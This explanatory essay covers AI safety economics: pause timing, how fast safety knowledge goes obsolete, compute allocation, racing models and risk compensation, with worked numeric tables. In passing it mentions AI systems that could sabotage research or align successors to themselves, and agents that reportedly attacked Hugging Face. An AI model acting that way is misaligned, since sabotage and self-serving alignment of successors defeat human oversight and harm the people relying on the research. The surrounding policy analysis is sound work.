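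Gan reruns the schedule that begins with a year of safety research, refitting the hazards to the same 75 percent. With full transfer, the schedule needed only 0.69 times the assumed productivity to keep both promises. With half the knowledge lost, it needs 1.07 times, so it fails even if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. Another schedule might do better, such as one that leaves more of the research until later, when there is less development ahead to make it obsolete.

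The lab also loses safety knowledge fastest near the end of a full-speed takeoff, when the systems it builds are becoming more dangerous. Capability then rises by about 0.35 a month. A lab with one unit of knowledge loses about 0.24 units a month and, at its usual safety share, gains only 0.086, so its stock shrinks even though its researchers are as productive as ever. The old methods still work on the old systems, so the fixed-capability tax on those systems stays low while the frontier tax climbs.

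## When the safety research should be done, and what a slowdown buys

If safety knowledge goes out of date as capability advances, a lab has a reason to delay some of its safety research. Later models also resemble the dangerous ones more closely and can do more of the research themselves. On these grounds, Amodei has criticised the 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause for at least six months. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei considers the letter premature because the models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

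The case for doing safety research early is that it protects every later system, while a late result helps with only the last few. Waiting for results is also safer early on, when the lab's current system can't yet do much harm.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan weighs these arguments in the same 18-month scenario. The lab pauses development once, for 12 months, and moves its capability-research compute to safety research. It then resumes its original path a year late. The risk without the pause is 75 percent in every row.

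| Safety research on the final system | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

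Better models alone don't justify waiting, and obsolescence alone justifies a delay of only two months. With both effects, the best time to start is month 9.2, when the lab has covered 18 percent of the capability range. Research is then about 22 percent more productive than at the start, and 57 percent of what the lab learns will still apply at the end, up from 50 percent. The lab loses about three percentage points in this case by choosing the wrong date, much less than the roughly 15 it loses when half its knowledge goes out of date.

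A risk ceiling can force the lab to start its pause later than it otherwise would. In the last row, with a ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 comply. An earlier pause doesn't produce enough lasting knowledge to protect the final systems, and a later one starts after the lab has exceeded the ceiling.

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down matters most late in the takeoff period, when haste is more dangerous and smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. Its disagreement with Gan comes partly from Gan's assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period. Gan finds that a late delay can be worthwhile if the danger continues after that.

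### Learning first and repeating the normal path

Gan uses the name "learn-then-replay" for the schedule described earlier, in which a lab does a year of safety research and then follows its original development path. Because compute keeps growing during that year, the replay needs only one eighth of the lab's compute instead of half. If compute doubled only once a year, the replay would need a quarter, and without any growth it would need half.

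If all the spare compute goes to safety research, Gan estimates an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. The 8 percent estimate assumes that safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as in the main scenario, the lowest productivity at which this schedule meets the risk ceiling. At the main scenario's productivity, the risk is 2 percent.

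The 13 percent figure understates the loss to customers, who get nothing until month 30. The loss looks small only because most of the five years' service comes later, when the lab has far more compute. It equals about 1.8 times everything customers would have received in the first two years. Gan also takes as given that compute grows 32-fold in those 30 months, but a lab with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for that growth.

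A milder version looks more practical. The lab spends 7.5 months on safety alone, then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. This reduces service over five years by 4.1 percent and leaves a risk of 8 percent, but only if safety research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario. Customers still lose about half of their service over the first two years.

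### Who should give up the compute

A lab can do more safety research without stopping development. It can take the compute from customers, or take it from capability research and advance more slowly. Gan compares these sources in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, using the same scenario. The regulator caps customers' loss at 11.5 percent of the service they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

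If the compute for safety research comes from customers' share, they get less service, but new capabilities still arrive on time. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models. The delay also gives safety researchers more time before each advance, so the same amount of compute removes 25 percent more hazard.

Whether the extra protection is worth the delay depends mainly on what Gan calls the value of finishing. After the takeoff period, the lab no longer needs compute for capability research. If all of that compute can go to customers, their share jumps from 45 percent before any extra safety work to 95 percent, and every month of delay postpones that jump. In that case, customers lose 68 percent more when the lab takes compute from capability research than when it takes compute from them directly, and protection is only 25 percent greater.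 Taking compute directly from customers therefore costs them less per unit of protection.

If the freed compute is useless to customers, perhaps because the lab built it for training, their share of compute returns to only 45 percent. They then lose 6 percent less when the lab takes compute from capability research than when it takes compute directly from them, so capability research is the better source on both counts. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff period.

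This result depends on how the lab divides its compute at the start. If capability research has more than 64 percent of the compute, taking a little away hardly slows it, so the lab should move compute away from it whatever happens afterwards. Anthropic's registration statement implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes that such a lab should get extra safety compute by slowing capability work. But the rest of the spending includes compute for free users and internal use, so capability research may have had less than 64 percent.

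The size of the sacrifice also matters, because each further cut hurts customers more when they have less compute left. In the main scenario, once customers give up more than about 30 percent of their service, taking compute from capability research does less harm, even if customers could use all the compute that research frees at the end.

### Why customers should pay early

If customers give up a constant share of compute, the lab can raise the share for safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent, which lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent. Doing more of the safety work early lowers the risk to 51 percent for the same total loss of service. Safety research then starts with over a third of all compute and drops back to 5 percent halfway through the capability range. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. This approach does not delay capabilities,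 and letting the lab cut capability research as well would lower the 51 percent by less than one point.

Safety work takes less from customers when it is done early, because the lab has less compute then and its models are less useful. By Gan's measure, a given share of compute is worth about 2.7 times as much to customers after a year as at the start. The hazard still ahead at full speed falls by only about 11 percent in that year. In the first year, then, the smaller loss to customers is a stronger reason for early research than the number of later systems it protects.

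In the growth models of Jones and Aschenbrenner, by contrast, safety work should increase as society grows richer. Gan traces the difference to three assumptions. One is that extra consumption matters less to richer people in those models, whereas Gan's budget gives a unit of service the same weight at every date, so the loss from giving up a fixed share of the service increases as the service grows.

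The growth models also have no date at which the danger ends, so protection that arrives late still covers a long future, whereas in Gan's scenario a discovery in the last month protects only that month. Finally, safety learning in Gan's main scenario depends on the share of compute rather than the amount, so waiting for more chips has no benefit.

For a takeoff period of 18 months, Gan's way of valuing service seems reasonable, because people have little time to get rich. The assumption that the danger ends is harder to defend, but Gan finds that continuing danger weakens the case for early research without reversing it. The case would reverse only if safety research became well over three times as productive during the period.

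### When waiting stops paying

Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) and Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) both address how long to wait. Gan says both compare the safety a developer gains by waiting with the hazard of waiting, and derives the earlier formula for the value of a month from the same condition. In that formula's notation, waiting stops being worthwhile when m × A, the hazard a month of research removes, falls to w, the hazard the month adds.

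Suppose the remaining hazard is 0.20, each month of research removes 5 percent of what remains, and each month of waiting adds a risk of 0.002 from dangers that the research doesn't affect, such as war. The first month of research removes 0.010 of hazard, five times the risk that waiting adds. After about 32 months, the remaining hazard is about 0.04. Another month would remove only about 0.002, which is no more than waiting adds, so the developer should go ahead.

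In Gan's model, the hazard of waiting comes from the lab's own AI, so safety research reduces it too. As research proceeds, the benefit and the hazard of waiting another month shrink in proportion, so if the first month is worth waiting, every later month is too. The lab should therefore either not pause or pause for as long as its lead over rivals allows.

Bostrom adds a multi-phase model in which a later pause can be worth more than an early one. Gan drew on this model for the table rows where safety research becomes more productive. Bostrom also lists ways a pause can backfire, including a compute overhang, which is a stock of unused computing power that could make progress very fast after the pause.

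### The 2026 pacing proposals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. He acknowledged that delay does harm, and mentioned that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he had changed his mind about the speed of progress because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

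His argument draws on both sides of the timing debate. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he regards current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight", so research on them should now be productive. He also wants extra time before models reach critical levels of capability. He believes that even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and testing.

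Amodei wants outside evaluators to work permanently inside each frontier company, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a global arrangement. He doesn't propose to stop training, and he has called for measures to keep China from overtaking the United States and its allies.

The AI Futures Project proposes more specific rules. The simplest is a temporary pause during which companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The government could then set minimum shares, such as 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety. Alternatively, it could bar companies from using an AI model for AI research until nine months after the model finished training. This would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage the research or align its successor to itself. The group prefers to cap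 each company's risk, which is what Gan's ceiling represents.

A required minimum of safety research is hard to enforce because companies could pass off capability work as safety work. The AI Futures Project would therefore make them publish nearly all the code and results from that work, so that any capability advance would also help their rivals. It prefers the risk cap partly because a cap slows a lab when the danger is high, whereas a fixed limit on research compute gains most of its extra time while systems are still weak.

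Gan tested such rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Minimum shares lowered the risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. A pause that moved the freed compute into safety also lowered it in all ten, by 21 to 68 points. Under the risk cap, the change in risk ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. For this test, Gan lengthened the nine-month rule to 21 months so that it used up a full year of lead. Under that rule, the change ranged from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise.

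The pause that gives all compute to customers uses the time poorly. At the start of the takeoff period in Gan's scenario, a month of this pause removes less than a quarter as much hazard as a month in which the freed compute goes to safety research. The AI Futures Project would like to allow safety research during the pause, but expects that it will be hard to tell apart from capability research.

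### Whether a pause wastes a lead

A developer that pauses gives rivals time to catch up. If its safety research achieves little in the meantime, it has used up its lead and is hardly any safer. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this kind of slowdown "burning a lead" and notes that the lead may provide very little time if everyone is racing. A complete shutdown of AI development could even prevent the alignment research that the pause was meant to allow.

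The strength of this objection depends on how productive safety research is. The table below applies Gan's formula to a pause at the start of the takeoff period. During the pause, compute for capability research is moved to safety research, and afterwards development follows its original path. In every row, the risk without a pause is 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk after a one-year pause | Risk after a two-year pause |
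|---|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 15% | 3% |
| Half as high | 37% | 15% |
| A quarter as high | 55% | 37% |

If the research produced nothing, the risk would be slightly above 75 percent and the critics would be right. But even at a quarter of the assumed productivity, a year lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. The objection therefore holds only if safety research is very weak or losing the lead is very harmful. The table leaves out the harm from losing the lead because Gan's model has no active rival.

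Carlsmith replies to opponents of slowing down that safety progress takes time, even when AIs do most of the alignment work. Anyone who accepts that humanity would survive some realistic cases only by slowing down, and still rejects doing so, is in effect planning to die in those cases. This is a good argument for being able to slow down, but it doesn't show that a particular pause would work. Carlsmith also accepts that the downsides of slowing down may sometimes outweigh the benefits, even when serious risk remains.

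Other critics think that a year or two is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, doubts that developers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China were determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

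Gan's numbers partly support him. A one-year pause leaves a 15 percent risk even with productive research, and a two-year pause is longer than the one year the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up. Learn-then-replay cuts the risk to 2 percent with a one-year delay, but requires cutting off customers for 30 months.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the risks depend heavily on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make them very small. Lifland notes that Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the risks can be made very small. In thezvi's view, careful operation solves most of the problems with today's systems,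 but this doesn't show that it will be enough for superintelligence.

An international slowdown also needs governments to want one. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

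## How competition can use up a fall in the tax

In calculating what a pause achieves, Gan assumes that a lab uses everything it learns to make its planned systems safer. A lab with a rival could instead use that knowledge to build a more powerful system that is as risky as the old one, which is known as risk compensation.

The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, a page from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), presents a puzzle about how an alignment breakthrough could fail to reduce risk. In its scenario, the breakthrough lets developers align many AI systems with fairly little loss of performance, and every relevant company and government learns about it. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

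### The safety-performance trade-off

One answer comes from a model that Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe described in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, which worked with Trager to turn the model into the web app, explains the model with a curve showing the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. Like an investor choosing between risk and return, a company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system and a larger reward, provided no disaster happens.

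A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer. If companies kept performance the same, the whole gain would go to safety. But each company can now add performance at less risk than before, and it falls behind if its rivals do so and it doesn't. By the time they stop, their systems may be no safer than they were before the breakthrough.

The process ends when companies reach what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, where any further performance is prohibitively expensive. From then on, safety research always reduces the risk. A small fall in the alignment tax may therefore achieve nothing, while a large one takes companies to the boundary and makes their systems safer. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary, while more careful companies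 could still become more reckless.

### An example with two labs

A simple example, which isn't taken from the working paper, shows how the whole gain can disappear. Two identical labs choose performance levels p and q. The first lab wins with probability p/(p + q), the same rule that Jensen and colleagues use, and its system is safe with probability e^(−τp). Here τ (tau) measures how much risk each unit of performance adds, so safety research lowers τ. A lab receives 1 if it wins with a safe system and 0 otherwise. Its expected payoff is

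U = p/(p + q) × e^(−τp).

The value of p that maximises U also maximises its logarithm, which is easier to work with:

ln U = ln p − ln(p + q) − τp.

For each small unit of extra performance, ln U changes by

1/p − 1/(p + q) − τ.

The first two terms together are the gain from a better chance of winning, and the last is the loss from extra risk. The lab raises p until the gain equals the loss. Because the labs are identical, they choose the same level, so q = p and the condition becomes 1/p − 1/(2p) = τ. The left side is 1/(2p), which gives

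p = 1/(2τ).

Each system is then safe with probability e^(−τp) = e^(−1/2), or about 61 percent. Because τ cancels out, research that lowers it has no effect on safety.

Suppose τ starts at 0.5, so each lab chooses p = 1. A breakthrough halves τ to 0.25. If both labs stayed at p = 1, safety would rise to 78 percent. But either lab could then do better by raising its performance, and they stop only when both reach p = 2. Performance has doubled, but safety is back at its original 61 percent and each lab still wins half the time.

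Now suppose neither lab can go beyond p = 2. If τ falls to 0.1, each would choose p = 5 if it could but has to stop at 2, and safety rises to e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent.

| τ | Safety if both labs stay at p = 1 | Performance without a limit | Safety without a limit | Safety with a limit of p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 5 | 61% | 82% |
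| 0.05 | 95% | 10 | 61% | 90% |

The figure of 61 percent depends on how the contest works. With five labs instead of two, each chooses p = 0.8/τ and safety drops to 45 percent. Safety also drops if a small lead counts for more. If the chance of winning is p²/(p² + q²), two labs choose p = 1/τ and safety is 37 percent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads produce a larger chance of victory.

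Keeping the breakthrough secret hardly makes the winning system safer. If only one lab's τ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, that lab's system becomes 66 percent safe and the lab wins 59 percent of the time. Its rival raises performance to keep up, which leaves the rival's system only 56 percent safe. The winner's system is 62 percent safe on average, one point more than before.

### Why the whole gain disappears

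In the example, competition uses up the whole safety gain from the breakthrough for two reasons. First, winning depends only on the ratio of the labs' performance, so two labs at p = 10 have the same chances as two labs at p = 1. Second, the breakthrough cuts risk in the same proportion at every level of performance. The labs can therefore scale up together until the risk is back where it started.

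Suppose instead that the research makes the first unit of performance half as risky but leaves each further unit as risky as before. Both labs then stay at p = 1, and safety rises to 78 percent. Research that carries over poorly to more powerful systems thus has an odd advantage, because it lowers the fixed-capability tax on existing systems without making it more attractive to build more powerful ones.

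In the two-team race described by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, halving the tax removed the danger entirely. Performance in that race has a limit, which a team reaches by taking no precautions. A lower tax brings a careful team closer to that limit, which leaves it less to gain by skimping on safety. The two-lab example has no such limit, and a lower tax lets a lab gain more performance for the same added risk.

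So it matters a great deal whether frontier labs are near a limit. Shortages of chips, power or data could impose one for a while. But the limit may also move, and Modeling Cooperation says its account leaves out safety research that pushes it outwards. It expects such research to lead to some risk compensation, though probably less than among companies far from the limit.

### Shared losses, liability and binding standards

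The labs in the example are indifferent between losing the race and causing a disaster. Jensen and colleagues include a cost, d, that each developer pays if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Adding this to the example makes a lab's own risk 1 + d times as costly. It doesn't make winning more valuable, because the rival's system is equally likely to fail. The labs now stop where 1/(2p) = τ(1 + d), so

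p = 1/(2τ(1 + d)).

If a disaster is as bad as the prize is good, d is 1 and safety rises from 61 to 78 percent. With d at 4, safety is 90 percent. Liability also raises safety. If a winner whose system fails must pay damages equal to the prize, safety is 82 percent. This is higher than with a shared loss of the same size because liability also makes winning less attractive. In practice, though, a lab can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the lab is worth.

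Both measures raise safety, but neither stops the erosion. Because τ still cancels out, safety stays at its new level even when research makes the technology safer. Gan divides the pressure to race into impatience, the harm that a lab's risk does to others, and the contest itself. Making labs bear that harm leaves impatience and the contest in place.

A binding standard can preserve the safety gain, depending on what it limits. A rule that caps performance at p = 1 has the same effect as a technical limit, and safety rises to 78 percent when τ falls to 0.25. A rule that requires 80 percent safety holds safety at 80 percent for any τ, so halving τ from 0.5 to 0.25 lets the labs raise performance from 0.45 to 0.89. The research makes this rule easier to obey, which may help it survive politically, but the public gets more safety only if the regulator tightens the rule. At a τ of 0.25, the regulator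 could require 89 percent safety and leave the labs with the same performance as before the breakthrough.

The standard must also be strict enough to change what labs do. In the example, a requirement of 60 percent would have no effect, because the labs already choose 61. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a formal model of performance and safety to argue that weak rules can even make things worse.

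Customers may provide some of the pressure for safety that a regulator would. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the benefits of reliable systems, along with liability and coordination, among the things that can keep competition from reducing safety. If buyers avoid unreliable systems, a lab needs safety to win. Pressure from buyers probably works better for faults they notice than for rare catastrophes that mostly harm other people.

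A very uneven race also reduces the pressure. Jensen and colleagues find that if a disaster would harm the players, a large enough compute subsidy for one of them can make the chance of a disaster as small as anyone likes. The others can hardly compete, so the subsidised player can spend its cheap compute on safety. But a small subsidy can make the outcome less safe. They assume that a better system doesn't increase the prize, and they checked the result numerically for many combinations of parameters but did not prove it in general.

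### When a safety gain raises the risk

Trager and colleagues' model also has a special case in which a breakthrough leaves the total risk higher than before. According to Modeling Cooperation, this happens only if the safety improvement works at all levels of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. It considers both assumptions quite restrictive and the case highly unlikely in practice.

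In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related paper on races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) treat the danger as less unusual. They conclude that when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making those technologies safer.

Safety research could increase the risk that a state runs. Suppose that a state can deploy a weak version of a weapon with a 5 percent chance of disaster or a powerful version with a 20 percent chance. It would accept up to 12 extra percentage points of risk for the powerful version, but the difference is 15, so it chooses the weak one. Research then cuts the powerful version's risk to 15 percent. The difference is now only 10 points, so the state switches, and its risk triples from 5 to 15 percent. Further research reduces that risk, but the world is safer than it was at the start only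 if the powerful version's risk falls below 5 percent.

A state that feared its rival more might have accepted 20 extra percentage points of risk and used the powerful version all along. The same research would then have lowered its risk from 20 to 15 percent. As in Modeling Cooperation's account, the research does more good among developers who were already taking the greatest risks.

Reversal can also happen because developers overestimate a breakthrough. If research lowers τ from 0.5 to 0.4 but both labs believe it is 0.25, they choose p = 2 and safety falls from 61 to 45 percent. Correcting such beliefs raises safety. If both labs believe τ is 0.25 when it is really 0.5, safety is 37 percent, and a test that reveals the true value raises it to 61 percent. The test does this by giving the labs a reason to choose lower performance, not by making systems safer at a given level of performance.

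### Risk compensation in other fields

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset the new safety features in their cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, including follow-ups to his, found little or no such effect. Modeling Cooperation gives seat belts and bicycle helmets as examples of the usual pattern, in which riskier behavior offsets only part of the safety benefit.

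The evidence for a large effect is stronger in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007; Pope and Tollison, 2010). This makes sense, because a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, while a commuter who drives recklessly saves only a few minutes. Commercial flying is closer to commuting. Early aircraft were so dangerous that few people flew in them. Safer aircraft made mass air travel possible, which created more opportunities for crashes. But an airline gains little from flying recklessly, so further safety work made each flight much safer.

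AI development probably resembles motor racing more than commuting, at least when a small lead matters a great deal. The comparison is imperfect because a racing driver bears much of the harm from a crash, while most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the lab. Modeling Cooperation considers emerging technologies more prone to risk compensation, partly because they can harm others in this way and partly because they are unregulated.

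*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that developers would respond to lower risk at all. Participants in the experiment repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought a larger immediate payoff and moved them ahead faster, but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. How often they chose the unsafe option depended on the state of the race, not on the level of risk or their attitude to it. If real developers behaved like this, a safety breakthrough wouldn't by itself make them more reckless, and most of the safety gain would remain. But the participants risked only a private setback in a simple game. A company with lawyers, insurers and safety staff may watch the level of risk more closely.

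The effect is hard to measure in any field because people take time to notice that something has become safer and to change their habits. If the two labs took a year to raise performance after the breakthrough, safety would be 78 percent during that year and 61 percent afterwards. A researcher who measured only the first year would conclude there was no risk compensation. The year of lower risk would still be a benefit.

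### How much of the gain survives

Defenders of safety research can reply that complete erosion is an extreme case, and that partial erosion still leaves people safer. This seems right for many plausible versions of the example. Suppose that each unit of performance costs a lab 5 percent of the prize, because chips and researchers are expensive. The labs then stop where

e^(−τp) × (1/(4p) − τ/2) = 0.05.

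When τ halves from 0.5 to 0.25, performance rises from 0.77 to 1.29 and safety from 68 to 72 percent. If the labs had left performance unchanged, safety would have reached 82 percent, so competition uses up about 10 of the 14 percentage points that safety could have gained. Rising costs act as a soft version of the performance limit, and the more they restrain the labs, the more of the gain goes to safety.

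The reply is also strong if labs already build the most powerful systems they can, because they then have no restraint to relax. This has arguably been close to true for most of the industry's history. In 2026 there were signs of restraint, such as OpenAI's reported decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Research that kept the model within its authorised scope would make it safer, but might also lead OpenAI to release it, along with any other dangers it poses. More restraint therefore leaves more room for risk compensation.

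Models of these one-off choices also leave out races that continue while safety improves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that firms could keep racing even if safety progress is very fast.

Even if competition uses up the whole fall in the tax, people get better systems for the same chance of disaster, which could be worth a lot in medicine or science. But more powerful systems may also do more damage when they fail. If a disaster at p = 2 harms twice as many people as one at p = 1, the breakthrough in the two-lab example doubles the expected harm, even though the chance of a disaster hasn't changed.

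## How fast rivals advance while safety also advances

Unlike the two labs in the earlier example, real labs keep choosing how fast to go while safety research continues. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would limit their progress to the pace of safety research without a government forcing them to.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

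At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which serves as the safety range, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, even if both firms then pause. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

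A firm's profits grow at rate α per unit of capability it adds and shrink at rate β per unit its rival adds. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

In the simplest case, the hazard rate has the same value, λ, whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold and discount future profits at a rate r. If they pace, moving at speed g, profits grow at g(α − β) a year without risk. If they race, profits grow at α − β, but each year carries the hazard λ. As multiples of current annual profit, the two futures are worth

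pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))  and  racing: 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the extra profit growth from racing, so the firms compare that growth directly with the danger, and the discount rate does not affect the comparison.

Firms can keep racing even when pacing is better for both. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up its own growth, worth α per unit, without the benefit of a slower rival. If it is ahead, it can stay safely at the threshold, but only until the rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing therefore remains an equilibrium as long as λ is at most (1 − g)α. Above this second cut-off only pacing is possible, below the first only racing is, and between them either can happen.

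In the table, α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, so α − β is 0.2. One unit of capability is what a racing firm gains in a year.

| Safety speed g | Lowest hazard at which pacing is possible | Highest hazard at which racing is possible | Outcome at a hazard of 0.08 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Only racing |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.125 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Only pacing |

In the first row, the firms race despite a 55 percent chance of a disaster within ten years, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

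In the second row, with r at 0.3, pacing is worth 6.7 times current annual profit to each firm, and racing is worth 5.6 times. Both would rather pace, but each needs to believe that the other will. If the frontier starts so far ahead that safety would need more than about ten months to catch up, both firms do better by racing on, because waiting is too costly and dangerous.

### Fast safety progress doesn't always end the race

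Faster safety progress (a higher g) has two opposing effects on a firm's choice between racing and pacing. A racing firm gets less far above the threshold, which can make racing less dangerous and so more attractive. But pacing firms can also advance faster, which leaves less to gain from racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under their assumptions, the second effect is at least as strong as the first, so a higher g favours pacing.

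With a constant hazard, both cut-offs shrink to zero as g approaches 1, and fast enough safety progress rules out the racing equilibrium. This result depends on the hazard jumping to its full level as soon as the frontier passes the threshold. If the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the frontier's distance past the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g gets to 1. At a g of 0.99, a racing firm gains almost nothing over a pacing one, but it also moves away from the threshold so slowly that it takes on very little danger. With the figures above, racing remains an equilibrium at every g below 1 if each unit of distance adds no more than 0.05 a year to the hazard.

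The race that remains is mild for a long time. After ten years with g at 0.99, the frontier is only 0.1 units above the threshold and the hazard is at most 0.005 a year. Fast safety progress can therefore make a race much safer without ending it.

### Progress that rivals can't see

In the model so far, each firm knows immediately what the other has built. Real labs, however, often use new AI models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of L years between developing a capability and deploying it, and rivals learn about it only at deployment. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can then build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival reacts.

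The threat of a renewed race deters cheating. The longer the lag, the more a cheat gains before the race resumes. In the second row of the table, pacing survives a lag of up to about 3.1 years. If the hazard is 0.06 instead of 0.08, the firms have less to fear from a race, and pacing survives only if the lag is at most 11 months. Below the lower cut-off, the firms prefer to race, so no amount of openness helps.

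This gives outside evaluators a purpose besides checking safety. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an organisation such as METR, working inside a lab, could reveal progress before deployment and so make pacing easier to sustain. That supports Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside every frontier company, provided rivals learn enough from them to notice cheating.

Openness about capabilities can reduce safety when firms are already racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, but may drastically cut safety to win if they learn they are close. In their model, public information about capabilities is usually, but not always, less risky than private information.

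### If firms could speed up safety research

Fudenberg and Koh fix g in advance, so the firms in their model can decide how fast to approach the threshold but can't make the threshold rise faster. Letting firms pay for safety research would probably widen the gap between the two outcomes.

With a constant hazard, the value of racing doesn't depend on g, so two firms that expect to race forever would pay nothing to raise g. Under pacing, safety is the only limit on growth. Raising g from 0.75 to 0.80 would increase each firm's value by about 7 percent, so both would have a reason to fund the research, even if each would rather the other paid.

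Each outcome could then reinforce itself. Firms that pace would fund safety research, which raises g and makes racing less attractive. Firms that race would neglect safety research, so g would fall and pacing might become impossible. Of two industries with the same technology, one could end up pacing and the other racing because their firms started with different expectations of each other. Racing reinforces itself less if the hazard grows as safety falls further behind, because racing firms then also benefit from safety research.

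Safety research would also take staff and compute away from capability work, so spending on it raises g but lowers a firm's top speed. If only one firm funded the research, it would fall behind while protecting its rival. This is a reason to expect too little safety research unless both firms contribute.

### Why three labs race so fast

How much competition speeds up the labs depends on what they stand to win and how much of the danger they bear. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies both by adding rivals to the single-lab takeoff model. Three labs each choose a constant share of compute for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' future earnings.

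If there is no catastrophe, half of the industry's value goes to the winner of what Gan calls the contest, and the other half is divided equally. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning. A lab a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with one third of the time if all three are tied.

Suppose the three labs are considering a month of extra delay. If a common rule delays them all, nobody's chance of winning changes, and each lab loses only 0.25 percent from a month of discounting. A lab that delays alone also loses about 2.5 percent through worse odds, for a total of 2.75 percent, and it removes only the danger from its own work, a third of what the common rule would remove. A lab would therefore choose to delay alone only if a month's delay by all three would lower cumulative hazard by at least about 0.083, three times the lone lab's loss. Under the common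 rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to justify the delay.

Gan calls the second effect the hazard externality. It multiplies the effect of the contest, so removing either one greatly slows the race.

| What drives the labs | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared hazard | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
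| Shared hazard without a contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most a year of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

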